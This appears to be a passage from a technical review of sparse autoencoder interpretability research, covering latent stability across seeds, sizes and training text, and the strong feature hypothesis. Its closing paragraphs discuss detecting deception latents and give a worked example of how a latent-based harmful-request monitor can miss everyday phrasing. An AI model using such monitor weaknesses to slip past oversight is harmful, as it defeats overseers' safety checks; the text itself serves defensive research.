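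Matching latents by direction would pair French with questions, while matching them by activity would correctly pair the two French latents. An intervention might support either matching. If layer 6 reads $F$ from the first coordinate, raising that coordinate by 1 before the layer raises the second coordinate after it, which supports matching by activity. If layer 6 recomputes $F$ from other information, the change stays in the first coordinate, which supports matching by direction. A researcher who says that two latents are "the same feature" therefore has to specify which test they are using.

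Matches by direction in Gemma 2 may also partly reflect how the SAEs were initialised. Google DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that it had used the same random seed for every SAE in its Gemma Scope collection (*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*). SAE Match, which pairs latents between layers, used that collection, so some of its pairs may be similar because they started from the same direction. The shared seed can't be the whole explanation, though, because the method found almost no pairs with the same meaning in the first ten layers.

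### Four candidates

The simplest hypothesis is that each layer has its own dictionary of features. It would have to explain why neighbouring layers seem to share so much and how one layer's units produce the next layer's. It would count against this hypothesis if two layers' outputs together revealed a feature that no layer's dictionary contains, or if later layers regularly used combinations that have no unit in the dictionary.

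A second candidate is one set of features for the whole model, each with its own direction at every layer, as in a crosscoder. This allows for feature drift but needs a rule for when a feature has become a different one. If a feature persists from layer 10 to layer 20, changing the layer 10 activations along its direction there should change the layer 20 activations along its new direction. If such changes mostly had no such effect, the shared latent would only record that the two directions tend to be active together.

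The basic units could instead be mechanisms in the weights, like the components that parameter decomposition looks for. Features would then be what these mechanisms read and write. A proponent of this view has to explain why so many directions in the activations can be clearly interpreted without reference to any particular mechanism. The view would be much less appealing if two decompositions of the same weights were equally accurate and simple but divided the weights differently.

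Finally, there may be no privileged set of features. Different dictionaries would then be alternative ways of dividing up the same activations, some more convenient than others. Anyone who holds this view has to explain why independent training runs agree as much as they do. It would be strong evidence against this view if SAEs converged on the same latents regardless of seed, size and training text, and interventions also showed that later layers use those latents individually.

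### Different random seeds

Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents each on the sixth MLP of Pythia-160M. The SAEs received the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and differed only in their starting weights. An algorithm paired their latents one to one, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. A latent counted as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner and both similarities were at least 0.7. Only 42% of latents were shared. For SAEs with about 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%.

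Adding more runs let more latents find a match, but the gains were slow. With nine SAEs on the Pythia MLP, about 35% of one SAE's latents still had no match in any of the other eight. Latents found in more runs were easier to describe on average, but some unmatched ones also had good descriptions. For example, one was active on abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, while the closest latent in another run was active on fragments of words.

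Very small dictionaries vary less between training runs. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) reports that 93% of latents matched across five seeds for an SAE with 15 latents, trained on sentences of reasoning. With so few latents, two runs have fewer ways to divide the space differently.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) ran the most detailed seed study, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 SAEs on the residual stream at layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents, 64 of them active per token. They called a latent stable if at least 95% of the other runs had a similar decoder direction, and unstable if at most 5% did. About 52% were stable and 10% unstable. Training on up to 10 billion tokens lowered the unstable share to about 8%, where it levelled off.

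Gerasimov and colleagues removed random sets of stable and unstable latents, taking four times as many unstable ones because they were active less often. Removing the unstable latents still did much less harm to reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions. The unstable latents also tended to respond to surface patterns, such as fragments of words or punctuation.

Stable latents nearly disappeared in a GPT-2 with random weights, although description scores could still be high. Stability therefore distinguished trained from random models in a case when description scores did not, which is a fairly good reason to think that stable latents reflect something the model learned.

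The type of SAE also affects the result, as a comparison at similar sparsity shows.

| SAE type | L0 | Variance explained | Unstable latents | Stable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |

Paulo and Belrose also found ReLU SAEs more stable than TopK ones. Song and colleagues found the reverse on Pythia-160M, where TopK SAEs reached an average similarity of 0.80 between matched latents. They had chosen each type's settings to maximise this score, and their ReLU SAE had many rarely active latents that lowered its average. An average of 0.80 could come from 75% of pairs with a similarity of 0.95 and 25% with 0.35, so it doesn't mean that 80% of latents match. The studies agree more on how stability varies with how often a latent is active. In Song and colleagues' TopK SAEs, average similarity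 rose from 0.51 for the rarest latents to 0.96 for the most common.

SAE training runs can disagree even when the data has true features. Song and colleagues generated data from 80 known directions and trained SAEs with 160 latents. The best-matching latents had an average similarity of 0.95 to the true directions, but the similarity between runs was 0.77. Each SAE had 80 more latents than there were directions, and training could set the extra ones in many ways.

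### Different sizes and different text

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) calls a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit splits into simpler ones). The paper compares eight SAEs with 768 to 98,304 latents on layer 8 of GPT-2 small.

One test of completeness adds latents from a larger SAE to a smaller one. If the smaller SAE already covers what a latent represents, adding it counts the same thing twice and makes the reconstruction worse. Latents with no close match in the smaller SAE tended to improve the reconstruction. For example, an SAE with 1,536 latents had one for the phrase "make sure", while the nearest directions in an SAE with 768 latents had a similarity of only about 0.3. The smaller SAEs were therefore incomplete, but the test doesn't show whether a much larger one would be complete.

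"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" tests whether latents are atomic by training a second SAE on the decoder directions of a GPT-2 SAE with 49,152 latents. The second SAE has 2,304 "meta-latents" and describes each direction with about four of them. For example, it split the direction for Einstein into parts including science, famous people and Germany. Given descriptions of a latent's parts, a language model picked the right latent from five options 73% of the time. But the meta-latents explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, and the rest of the Einstein direction may be specific to Einstein. Even a perfect split wouldn't show that GPT-2 treats him as a combination of these parts.

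In October 2026, Peng and colleagues presented the strongest evidence on the other side. They predicted that an SAE with suitable sparsity first learns the most common features, and that a larger one keeps these and adds rarer ones. They tested this with SAEs of 512 to 131,072 latents on two models that turn text into vectors for tasks such as search. About 70% of the latents in the 4,096-latent SAEs had a match in every larger SAE.

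In hierarchies such as places within larger places, a latent for the broad category sometimes became harder to find as the SAE grew, because narrower latents had taken over. It then returned in still larger SAEs. This would not happen if broad latents only split into narrower ones.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Seventy percent of 4,096 latents is about 2,900, or 2% of the latents in the largest SAE. A stable set of common latents can exist alongside many thousands that depend on the size of the dictionary, and Leask and colleagues found their combinations mainly in larger SAEs. Peng and colleagues didn't test the middle layers of a model that generates text, where the model is still building features.

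The training text matters as well. In pairs of SAEs that Peng and colleagues trained on different kinds of text, 26–59% of latents matched. PCA directions mostly didn't match at all, and the share that matched never exceeded 15%. So a good part of each dictionary doesn't depend on the text, but in many pairs more than half does.

Even the amount of training text has a large effect on which latents an SAE learns. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on 5 to 50 million tokens with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. At layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, an SAE trained on 5 million tokens preserved the model's predictions nearly as well as the reference did, but only 2% of its latents strictly matched the reference's. At 50 million tokens, 29% matched. Two SAEs trained on all 500 million tokens would presumably not match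 completely either, so 29% may be closer to the highest achievable match than it looks.

### Which disagreements later layers could settle

Some of this instability would remain even if a method used more layers. Crosscoders, like SAEs, can settle on different solutions from different starting points, and they have few examples from which to learn rare features. Ghosh and colleagues also prove that more data makes two SAEs converge only under certain conditions, including that all the best solutions contain the same features and that training gets close to one of them.

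Other disagreements arise because different descriptions fit one layer equally well. Gerasimov and colleagues found that their unstable latents differed between runs but occupied much the same subspace. They reproduced this in artificial data with 32 dimensions, using 80 directions spread over the whole space and 20 confined to a single plane. SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly in every run. The latents for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time, because the SAEs found the plane but divided it differently each time.

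Later computation could settle some of these cases. Suppose one SAE describes a plane with the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and another uses (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). If one neuron in the next layer reads the first coordinate and another reads the second, the first SAE matches the computation better. But if the next layer only rotates the plane, neither description matches its computation better, and the unit might be the plane itself. Leask and colleagues mention a real example, a group of GPT-2 latents for days of the week that together form a circle.

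It is unclear how much of the instability comes from such subspaces, and Gerasimov and colleagues say their results don't prove that every unstable latent does. Training on the model's output doesn't guarantee a unique set of features either, since the SAEs that Braun and colleagues trained only on outputs varied a lot between seeds.

### The strong feature hypothesis

Lewis Smith, then a researcher on Google DeepMind's interpretability team, argued in 2024 that much work on SAEs relied on a rarely stated assumption, the strong feature hypothesis. He accepted that models represent many things as directions. The hypothesis adds that models represent everything this way, and that each direction has one simple meaning. If so, a long enough list of features would describe the whole model, and one could check its safety by going through the list.

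Smith doubted that "simple meaning" is well defined. Dog could be a single concept or a collection of breeds, and there is no obvious way to decide which a model should use. Making the dictionary larger doesn't help, since an SAE with one latent for every training example would reconstruct every example without explaining anything. A direction could also be a real variable in the computation, like a counter in a computer program, without matching anything in the text. People usually interpret latents by looking at text that activates them, so they could easily miss such a variable.

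His deeper objection, which draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, is that a system can know something without storing it as a separate item. A chess program might contain an explicit rule for how knights move, but something still has to apply the rule. If that also needed a stored rule, the chain would never end, so at some point the system must simply behave in the right way. Similarly, if a program prefers one move to another because it searched 200 moves ahead, no single variable has to contain the reason. The same could be true of a goal. A bacterium acts as though it were trying to reproduce, but nothing in it represents that aim. A search through a model's features could then miss a dangerous goal because the model has no feature for it.

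One reader replied that it is hard to tell whether the hypothesis is false or whether it is true but people can't understand the features. Smith answered that a structure that has a clear role in the computation but doesn't break into separate directions, such as a multidimensional feature, would count against the hypothesis. Another reader said there is reason to expect directions at least some of the time, because if a layer combines several things and also makes a decision about one of them, the boundary for that decision defines a direction.

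Smith also said that the strong hypothesis seemed to predict a set of true features that large enough SAEs should converge on, and that he knew of no evidence for this even in toy models. The results of Peng and colleagues are now some evidence of partial convergence. They don't affect the argument from Dennett, because even a perfectly stable dictionary can leave out whatever the model does without representing it. Smith later wrote that he should have been more confident, and that SAEs are more useful for exploration than for finding a model's true variables.

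### Useful without being the model's own

That is close to the pragmatic position, which Paulo and Belrose also take, as do Leask and colleagues. A dictionary is one useful way to divide up the activations, and researchers should choose its size to suit the task. A company that wants to detect scam emails needs a latent that is reliably active on them, and if it wants to change a model's behaviour, it needs a direction with the right effect. Neither use requires the latent or direction to be a unit of the model's computation.

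The SAEs that Ghosh and colleagues trained on 5 million tokens support this view. Their individual latents identified concepts about as well as those of the reference SAE, although they shared almost no latents with it. This result is also a reason not to treat a good score as evidence that an SAE has found the model's features.

Song and colleagues accept a single SAE for exploration, but want claims about causes or safety to be backed by measurements of stability. One reason is that failing to find a latent for deception in one dictionary is weak evidence, since another seed might have produced one. Combining several runs reduces this risk, and Gerasimov and colleagues used this approach to build a more stable SAE without making its reconstructions noticeably worse. But their method favours latents that recur in most runs, so it could still miss a rare but important one.

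Stability wouldn't fix a latent that merges two features because they nearly always occur together. If chemical vocabulary and harmful intent share a latent, every run might learn it, with a value of 1.41 when both are present at strength 1. An alarm set at 1 would work well in tests on similar text. But a harmful request in everyday words would contain only the harmful intent feature and give a value of 0.71, which is too low to trigger the alarm. A monitor built on such a latent needs tests on text where one feature occurs without the other.
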